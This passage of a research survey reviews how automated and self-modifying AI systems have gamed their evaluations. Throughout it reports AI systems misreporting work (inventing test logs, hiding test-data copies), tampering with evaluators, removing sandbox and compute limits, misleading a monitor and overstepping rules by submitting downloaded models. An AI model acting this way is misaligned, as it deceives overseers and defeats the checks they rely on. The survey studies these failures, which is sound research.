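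A fixed procedure made the changes in that experiment. In a second design, the learner can also modify the instructions that modify it, so it is self-modifying in the full sense. A learner can also influence when the next check happens. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes this as learning to extend an evaluation until the reward statistics are reliable. In principle, a change that kept postponing the next check would also postpone its own removal.

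The larger limitation is that the algorithm takes the reward as given. If a change let the system keep collecting reward through a fault in the environment, the inequality would hold, and later changes would build on the fault. A useless change could also survive because the tasks happened to get easier after it. The mazes left little room for gaming, since the reward came from reaching a goal. *Goedel Machines*, a later paper by Schmidhuber, acknowledges that the success-story algorithm measures usefulness only by experience and finds similar drawbacks in Lenat's work. It proposes a machine that would have to prove a change useful before making it.

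### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

The best-known source on programs that evolve without deliberately modifying themselves is the collection by Lehman and colleagues. They asked researchers for stories of surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The accounts are first-hand, but a collection of the most striking stories can't show how often such results occur.

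One case involves digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. To study how they cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise anyway.

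Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly outside it. He changed the test to draw its inputs at random, as the normal environment did. This helped, but organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, which left no separate test for organisms to respond to.

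Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground. Some evolved into long poles with heavy tops, which fell over and swung their lower ends into the air. Their scores were almost ten times better, but Krcah saw when he watched them that they still weren't jumping.

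### Repairs that deleted the feature

The GenProg examples of empty lists, sleeping programs and deleted answer files come from the same collection. Lehman and colleagues also report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or banning the behaviour, but the results of a systematic audit were much less encouraging.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the published results of GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, which also accept any edit that passes the tests. GenProg's developers had reported that 414 patches together fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi and colleagues reran the patched programs and compared their output with the correct output. Only 110 of the 414 patches gave the right output on every test input, and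 only 5 of those were correct repairs. Among the 110 patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate searches had added. It did at least as well as the others.

| System | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that really passed the tests | Defects correctly fixed |
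|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

These figures are a little harsh, because 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes of function rather than bugs. But the verdict on the patches themselves is well supported. Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the fault in each wrong patch they analysed, and their judgements agreed with human developers' repairs.

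No patch edited the test files, but most of the 414 got through because the checks were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops and that is normally 0 for success. They did not check the image. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's test software ran it on the newly patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, or make it report success when a test had failed, and the test software would accept the patch. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches really passed.

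The deletions exploited a different weakness. The failing test was often the only one that used a particular feature, so removing the feature, or the check that was causing trouble, made the test pass. In libtiff, the patches for one defect removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which brought back a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

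GenProg had no language model and never changed its own code, so a system can game its evaluation without a language model or self-modification. Gaming can arise whenever a search tries enough candidates against a score that doesn't fully measure the goal. Self-modification can still make the consequences worse. A classifier system, for example, breeds new rules from those that have collected undeserved reward.

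Qi and colleagues also examined whether better tests would have led GenProg to correct patches. They repaired the faulty checks, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced one. GenProg found 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and after two more tests ruled those out, it found none. It may have failed because it could rarely construct a correct repair. A later system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were among the edits GenProg could make.

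## What have automated AI researchers done to their own experiments?

GenProg could delete code much more easily than it could write a correct repair. Language models can write whole programs, and since 2024 several teams have used them to carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. Most of these automated researchers rewrite an experiment or train another model rather than modify themselves, but a system would have to do the same kind of work to improve its own model. Because these systems write the code that produces their results, they have more chances than GenProg had to interfere with the measurement.

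### Sakana's AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI and two universities that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. A person supplies a small starting program, such as code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A language model then proposes about 50 ideas, rates each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to remove those already known. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider edits the experiment's code, and the system runs it. If a run fails or takes too long, the system sends the error to Aider, which has up to four attempts to fix it. After up to five experiments, Aider writes the paper and an automated reviewer scores it. Each paper cost about $10 to $15 to produce.

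The reviews could in principle guide the next round of ideas, creating a loop that would improve the research without changing the AI Scientist itself. To save time, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so the review scores did not guide the runs they report.

The paper describes three incidents that soon became well known. In one run, the AI Scientist added a line that made the experiment file launch itself again, and processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment ran over its time limit, the AI Scientist tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

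*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, adds that one of these edits changed the limit from two hours to four. Two of its authors also worked on the AI Scientist. The collection says that the AI Scientist ran in a "controlled sandbox", an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, but the 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 description is probably more accurate, since the researchers wrote it nearer the time and were admitting to weaker precautions.

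### Was the time limit off limits?

Readers who examined the released code objected that the AI Scientist had not broken out of anything. An outer program, which Aider cannot edit, calls Aider, runs the experiment and collects the results. Aider's whole job is to edit the experiment file. In the released version, the time limit is in the outer program. But Sakana's published screenshot shows an edit to the experiment file, next to timing code like that in the released templates. The readers inferred that an earlier version had kept a limit in the experiment file, among the experiment's ordinary settings.

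They also found nothing in the prompts or the code comments that marked the limit as fixed. The system had received a message that its run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and a request to fix the problem, and extending the limit is one way to do that. The relaunching script apparently came from an ambiguous prompt, which told the model that "we will run" a certain command after each change without making clear that a separate program would do this. The model took it as an instruction to include the command, it seems, and its note on the edit said that the next experiment would now start automatically. The saved copies of the model were just wasteful.

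This objection is mostly convincing, though it rests on a reconstruction. The screenshots match nothing in the released logs, and the original code might have contained a warning that nobody outside the project has seen. But Lu and colleagues give an example that supports the objection. They had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and they were pleased that the system noticed and fixed this in every successful run. The system had no obvious way to tell that it should repair the missing folder but respect the short time limit.

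Others replied that it matters little whether the system understood the limit, since a careless agent that removes barriers can do as much damage as a cunning one. That is a fair point about safety, and gaming does not require intent either. It still matters whether the limit was a rule, because lengthening it is cheating only if the experiment was supposed to fit within two hours. At most, the incidents show that the system got around a resource limit. Nobody has shown that the longer limit raised a score, and the AI Scientist did not alter its reviewer or get any better at research. Sakana's later AI CUDA Engineer is a much clearer case of gaming, because it exploited a fault in its evaluator.

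The 2024 paper mentions a less famous problem that fits the definition better. One of the starting programs trains a small model to predict the next character of a text and scores it by perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts. A few of the AI Scientist's ideas leaked information about later characters into the prediction. Perplexity fell because the model had partial access to the answer, and the unmodified evaluator recorded an improvement.

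Dharna and colleagues also report an automated discovery system that did tamper with its evaluator. Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses a language model to write and revise programs that construct mathematical objects. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told them that FunSearch had found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. It also returned the wrong type of number to confuse the scoring code. FunSearch's best-known result, the discovery of larger cap sets (sets of points in a grid with no three on a line), is still sound, since anyone can check a cap set without trusting the program that produced it.

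### The automated reviewer

Machine learning papers have no such simple check, so Lu and colleagues built a reviewer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference. It reads a paper's text but not its figures, writes five reviews, combines them and gives a score. They tested it on 500 papers submitted to another conference in 2022, counting a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. The data on human reviewers come from an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

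| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 31% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 39% | 52% |

The automated reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and bad papers. But it accepts bad papers at nearly twice the human rate, which is the more serious error when a system produces papers by the hundred. If a system wrote 1,000 papers and 100 deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept 61 good papers and 279 bad ones, so 18% of its acceptances would be right. Human reviewers with the error rates in the table would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of theirs would be right. Neither is a good filter, and a system that learned from the automated reviewer's decisions would have many accepted bad papers to learn from.

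The test may also overstate the reviewer's accuracy, because Lu and colleagues had only the final versions of accepted papers, which authors had polished after review, while the rejected papers were original submissions. The results also depend heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no adjustment of the threshold, the reviewer accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected.

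The reviewer's scores show no sign that it was generous to the AI Scientist. The averages ranged from 2.0 to about 4.1, depending on the topic and the model, and the best paper got a 6. The ten papers Lu and colleagues highlighted scored between 3 and 5. But when they studied one of these closely, they found faults that the reviewer had only partly noticed, including a network layer that did not do what the paper said. The paper also called an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 a 3.3% improvement, although lower is better on that measure. In an early version of the system, the prompt asked for extra comparisons in every paper, and the system sometimes invented a whole table of them.

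Independent assessments were harsher about the research. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, and 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also judged the novelty of its own ideas, and it passed some that were already well established. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults that a reader of the finished paper would miss, such as leaked test data or results selected after seeing the test scores. They found several in the two systems they examined, and could detect such faults much more reliably from the logs and code than from the paper alone. Sakana's reviewer reads only the paper, so it is poorly equipped to catch them.

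The developers of a later version of the AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, which accepted one after human review. Dharna and colleagues cite this result, along with the 2026 journal article on the system. The acceptance is better evidence than automated reviews, but one workshop paper isn't enough to establish how often the system's work is sound.

### METR's research tasks

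METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured gaming on research tasks with automatic scores. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers RE-Bench, a few open-ended research problems such as making a training program run faster, and HCAST, a much larger set of mostly software tasks. METR found that o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, gamed 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (30%) but 8 of 1,087 on HCAST (0.7%).

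METR suggested that the difference arose partly because agents could see the scoring code on RE-Bench, which is likely but not certain because the tasks also differ in other ways. The models mostly exploited the evaluator. When the score depended on speed, some changed how the program measured time. Others searched the evaluator's memory for the expected answer or replaced the function that compared answers.

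After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. So o3 could recognise the behaviour as unwanted when asked, which makes a simple misunderstanding of the task less likely than in the AI Scientist's case. Its answers don't show that it had considered the question during the run.

Asking the model not to game its task did not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives results for several prompts. The rate of gaming was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with one that asked the model to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the second prompt clearly did not reduce gaming by much.

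A threat worked better in a small replication. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a project from a programme run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, repeated the RE-Bench task that seemed easiest to game. The agent must make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster, while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. The o3 model gamed the task in all ten runs, but in only three out of ten when the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification. The drop is too large to put down to chance, but it comes from one model on one task.

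### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer agents could do a larger job, post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single graphics processor. It could write its own training code and choose its own data, but it was not allowed to train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. Another language model then checked the agent's code for signs of cheating, and any run it flagged got the base model's score.

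The agents have improved quickly. In March 2026 the best one averaged 23.2% across four base models and seven benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the official assistants built from the same models. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, against 44.8% for the official version. The November figures cover only one of the base models, so they are not directly comparable with the March ones.

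Some agents got their scores without doing the job. In early trials, OpenAI's Codex agent tampered with the evaluator, editing its software to inflate the results. Claude, Anthropic's model, downloaded a finished assistant instead of training one and submitted it as its own work. Rank and colleagues then clarified the rules and added the judge. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still submitted a finished assistant after its own training attempts had failed, and explained the decision in a comment in its code.

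Training on the test was the most common problem. In their later audit, Rank and colleagues counted 23 cases across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times and wrote in a comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied questions from HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, into what it called synthetic data. In one case it changed only the functions' names, adding "_custom" to each, so a filter that looked for the original names would have missed the copies.

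Other cases are less clear. Opus 4.6 also studied which test items its model had failed and generated training data for those weaknesses. Machine-learning engineers routinely do something similar, but with data set aside for the purpose. Opus 4.6 once used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, which could have been an honest mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test data for BFCL, a benchmark of calling software functions, apparently because the public copy labels that data "train".

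Rank and colleagues also cite this agent's 89% on BFCL, with one base model, as an example of an agent beating the official assistant, which scored 67%. The judge presumably cleared that run, since flagged runs lose their scores. But Rank and colleagues say the judge can miss cases, so a very high score from an agent with this habit deserves a closer look than usual.

The same agent also broke a rule against using OpenAI's paid service to make training data. It had access to the service only so that the evaluation could run. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it was not allowed to use the service to make training data, but it did so after several more hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the model could see by then.

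Opus 4.6's 84 runs accounted for 12 of the 23 flags, 8 of them on HumanEval. It had only 12 runs on that benchmark, so if no run was flagged twice, two-thirds of them were contaminated. Opus 4.6 was also the highest-scoring agent, and Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general trend is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, and GPT-5.3 Codex had only one of substance. Opus 4.6's predecessor wrote a filter to keep HumanEval problems out of its training data and then raised its model's score from 0% to 37%, so capable agents can evidently make real progress on this task.

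### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has used its own models to study how to make AI systems safer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on a problem that stands in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. A weak model labels some data, a stronger model trains on those imperfect labels, and the aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

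PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, a student trained on correct labels gets 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The result received wide attention, and in April 2026 the OECD added it to a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, citing the reward hacking as a concern (*Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research*, 2026).

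Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent cheating by removing all the correct labels from the agents' computers. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and got back only a PGR. Some agents worked out labels from these scores. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version that scored higher had the right answer. With the percentages above and a test of 1,000 questions, one answer would shift the PGR by 0.005, which is easy to see if the score is exact. They used this method on the five questions they were least sure of.

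The agents found other shortcuts too. On a task about checking solutions to maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On a similar task about code, they ran the programs to see which worked, which made both the weak teacher and the strong student unnecessary. Some agents trained a model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next model from it. None of the human researchers had predicted this. Limiting submissions stopped it only when the limit was around ten for the whole experiment. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

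The 0.97 came from a third task, about which of two chat replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues had chosen it because it was harder to game. They call the test set held-out, but the agents could query it without limit, and the researchers concede that it was in effect a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. The score therefore probably includes some luck and selection. The best method also worked when the researchers applied it to the maths and coding tasks, so the score was not all luck. A different method, which had scored 0.78, gave no clear gain when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. They suspect that they had not adapted it well enough.

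In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's Chen, Wen and Kirchner made cheating harder and counted how often it happened. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, in small models. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program scored their trained models only after a monitor had read and approved the training code. The researchers also kept another benchmark for each behaviour hidden throughout.

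A review of all the agents' records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. One of the reruns reached the top three for its task, but none of the methods the study reports came from these 39 attempts.

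This 2.4% isn't comparable to METR's 30%, so the lower rate doesn't show that models have become more honest. The models, tasks, safeguards and definitions all differed. METR counted tampering and exploits, while two-thirds of the cases here were repeated runs. Without those, the rate is 0.8%.

The review also covered only what the agents did, and a score can be misleading even when no agent cheats. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only large losses. A model's score on an instruction-following test had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method was rejected. The winning methods lowered that score for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if the methods had no real effect, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The models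 therefore probably did get worse at following instructions, but by too little for the check to detect.

The study's last experiment comes closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The main experiments had used this kind of audit as an independent test, but here the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence of a real gain.

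## How have agents that rewrite their own code got round their checks?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite any check inside that code. Lenat ran into this problem with Eurisko, and it came up again in 2023, when researchers began to build self-modifying agents from language models. Most of these agents edit only their harness, and an outside benchmark scores them. The clearest cases of gaming come from experiments where researchers left a limit or a detector in code the agent could change.

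### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a program, so it can take its own code as input. Its own score is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks D:

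score(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Here s is the starting program for a task, u is the function that scores it, and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this average, while the model stays the same.

With GPT-4, the improver got better over one to three rounds at finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits, and the gain held on 50 new problems. An improved version also beat the original on five other tasks. It scored 75% on a kind of logic puzzle, up from 21%, but only 22.1% on an assignment problem, up from 20.6%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell.

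Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the model and the scoring function. They first wrote these limits into the improver's own code, but GPT-4 often left them out of its revisions "for simplification". Without strict enforcement, most early versions still stayed within the limits. The versions that exceeded them scored higher, presumably because they used more computing and not a better method, so the loop selected those. In at least one proposal, GPT-4 tried to create a new copy of the model object with a higher limit.

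Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model would drop a safety setting. One setting in the original improver's code made it run candidate programs in a sandbox. They generated 10,000 independent revisions and searched each for text that turned the setting off or ran code directly. They found such text in 0.42% of GPT-4's revisions and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. With a comment in the code warning against changing the setting, the rates were 0.46% and 0.17%. The differences could be due to chance, but the warning clearly did not help much. In their comments, the models gave reasons for the change, such as efficiency.

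Even a rate of 0.42% per revision adds up over a long search. If revisions are independent, a loop that generates 500 of them has about an 88% chance of producing at least one without the sandbox. The loop would tend to keep that revision if dropping the sandbox raised the score. The experiment counted only proposals, so it doesn't show how often a loop would keep one.

Another false gain needed no access to the evaluator. The scoring function for the bit-string task divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test cases. Some revised code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the function reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The numerical library it used can compare every item in a column with every item in a row, so 30 test cases can produce 900 comparisons. If half of them match by chance, the function divides 450 by 30 and reports 1,500%. An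 impossible score is easy to notice, but the same fault could have gone undetected if it had raised accuracy from 60% to 70%.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove a change useful before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 instead tests each change on a coding benchmark. It begins with one agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that has tools for running commands and for viewing and overwriting whole files. The DGM archives every working descendant of this agent.

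In each round, the system draws a parent from the archive. The chance of being chosen depends on the agent's score α, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on n, the number of working children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from concentrating on a few early successes.

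OpenAI's o1 model then diagnoses a weakness in the parent, usually by reading the record of one task that the parent failed. It writes a proposal phrased as a request to a software engineer, and the parent carries it out by editing its own code. The system runs the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

One of the two benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves each problem by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agents had acquired tools for viewing a few lines at a time and replacing a single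 passage. They also made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

### Were the benchmark gains real?

The Polyglot gain was partly an artefact of selection. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used during the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, where most of the tasks were new. Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours agents that are lucky or happen to suit those tasks.

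Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark they had not been developed on.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
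| Polyglot, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The conclusion that the improvements generalise is well supported for the SWE-bench agent, which did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on that benchmark. The Polyglot agent's advantage nearly disappeared when it ran on other models. Gains did carry over between programming languages, however, since in another run an agent developed only on Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as one developed on tasks in all the languages.

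The system could have cheated on SWE-bench by storing answers in its code. There, o1 saw the private tests for the failed task and their results. It was told to keep its proposals general, but it could have written one that gave away the answer for the agent to store. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no hard-coded solutions. The cross-benchmark results support this finding, since stored answers to SWE-bench tasks would not have helped on Polyglot.

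*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* offers further evidence, though it was designed to test whether an edit fixes the failure that prompted it more often than it fixes the parent's other failures. Among 145 edits in the released logs, 12 fixed their target, compared with about 16 expected by chance. If o1 had been passing on answers, the targets should have been fixed unusually often. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a common leak is unlikely, though a rare one is still possible.

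The same result makes the DGM's progress look less deliberate. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The study simulated a search that used the DGM's rules for choosing parents, but in which edits were as likely to hurt as help. The median best score across these simulations was 51%, while the real system reached 50%. Selection among such edits could therefore account for the whole rise. The rise would still be real, because the simulated edits differed in real quality and the search kept building on the better ones.

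Luck weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. When the starting agent made all the edits, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%, 11 points lower than when agents edited themselves. They attribute the gap to self-improvement, but in the simulations the best score varied between about 37% and 65% from luck alone, so a gap of that size between two runs is weak evidence. Agents that edited themselves did produce working offspring more often, in 51% of attempts compared with 33% for the starting agent.

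The DGM's documented failures were repeatedly inventing test results and, in one case, tampering during a side experiment. Nobody has shown that its main benchmark gains were false.

### Invented test results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's invented tool results tended to appear when its context had grown very long. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when they had never run, and attributed their supposed run time of a thousandth of a second to a simulated database program.

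*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, reports that the invented log became part of the agent's context and that the agent later treated its changes as tested. The false log therefore served as evidence that the code had passed, which left the agent little reason to keep looking for bugs.

Sakana AI describes inventing logs as hacking the reward function, but that seems wrong for the ordinary runs, because the score came from real tests. If anything, the invented logs probably lowered it.

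### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues then tested, in a side experiment, whether the DGM could fix this behavior itself. They replaced the usual score with one for genuine tool use. The agent's code wrote markers into the record whenever a tool ran, so if the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and, if it avoided them completely, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

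Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One, node 96, scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use, and later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed result when no tool had run. Deletion partly hides the symptom, since the model still invents the result, but it also keeps the invented result out of the agent's later context, where it caused problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore reasonably count it as a legitimate partial solution.

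Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. This left the checker with nothing to detect, so the model could go on inventing results as before. The edit looked like routine tidying, with a comment in the new code about using a structured format in place of text markers.

This was evaluator tampering, and it worked even though the agent could not see the functions that searched for markers. The lines that produced the markers were in the agent's own main file, so it controlled what those functions read. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent gamed the check more often when it could see the functions, but they give no rates. Eurisko had the same weakness, because H59 could write to the list of discoverers without touching the code that awarded credit.

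If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, node 114's edit would probably have achieved nothing. In the main experiments, the benchmark's tests ran outside the agent, so it had no comparable line to delete. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and the agent cannot modify that part. Lenat's protected meta-level was much the same solution.

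The researchers caught node 114 because the DGM records every change in each lineage. Sakana AI says this record made detection easy, which is believable for an agent two edits away from the original. Detection would be harder in a lineage of hundreds of edits, particularly if each edit came with an innocent explanation.

### Does a better score mean a better improver?

The DGM favours high-scoring parents because its designers assumed that agents that code well will also be good at improving their own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in the DGM and a similar system, SICA, by comparing the score each system used to choose parents with the best score later achieved among an agent's descendants. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On Polyglot,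 it was 0.38 for the DGM and 0.27 for SICA.

An agent's score was therefore a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform, even without any gaming. In the DGM logs, edits by higher-scoring agents likewise helped no more than edits by lower-scoring ones.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) scores an agent by the share of attempted tasks that it and all its descendants solved. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent attempts 60 tasks. A solves 30 and its children solve 20 and 22, for a total of 72 out of 180, or 40%. B solves only 24, but its children solve 30 and 33, for a total of 87, or 48%, so HGM would usually build on B. This measure correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Those figures give more weight to estimates based on more evaluations. Without the weighting, HGM's advantage over the DGM shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against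 0.41, but grows on Polyglot.

HGM's practical advantage over the DGM was mostly speed. Starting from the same agent, HGM solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, but HGM used less than half the computing time.

Neither system lets agents edit the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues warn that a higher leaderboard score need not mean better general coding, because any agent may overfit to a benchmark. They therefore took an agent that had raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 53.2% to 61.4% and tested it on 207 problems that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent. This gain of 11 problems is proportionally smaller than the gain on SWE-bench Verified, but it is probably real.

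### Editing the process of improvement

In the DGM, the step that turned a failure into a proposal was fixed and designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that modifies agents, including itself. This second part receives the code, earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the code.

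The system also improved on tasks other than coding. Its score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71 on unseen papers, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewer. The starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise overstates the improvement. The score for writing reward functions for a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The agents had practised on making the robot walk and were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible, so this gain cannot come from memorising the test.

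To test whether the system had become better at improving agents, the researchers took the modifying part from those runs, froze it, and gave it 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to hard maths problems. The best agent it produced scored 0.63, while the original modifying part typically made no progress. This is good evidence that the system had learned something about improving agents that carried over to a new task. But the benefit may have been mainly a head start. In 200-round runs with nothing frozen, agents that began with the earlier improvements reached 0.64 and agents that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

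Among other things, the hyperagents learned to keep records, and wrote themselves a performance tracker and a memory file. In one entry, they recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and had fallen to 52% accuracy, which they attributed to an overcorrection in the previous round. These records are as easy to alter as Eurisko's slots were, and a false entry could mislead later edits, as the DGM's invented logs did. But the official scores came from outside the agents, so a false entry could not directly make an agent more likely to become a parent.

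The table shows how far self-modification extended in the main experiments.

| System | What it could edit | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver, including limits written into it | The language model, tasks and scoring function |
| DGM | The agent's code | The language models, diagnosis step, choice of parents and benchmark |
| HGM | The agent's code | The language models, search rules and benchmark |
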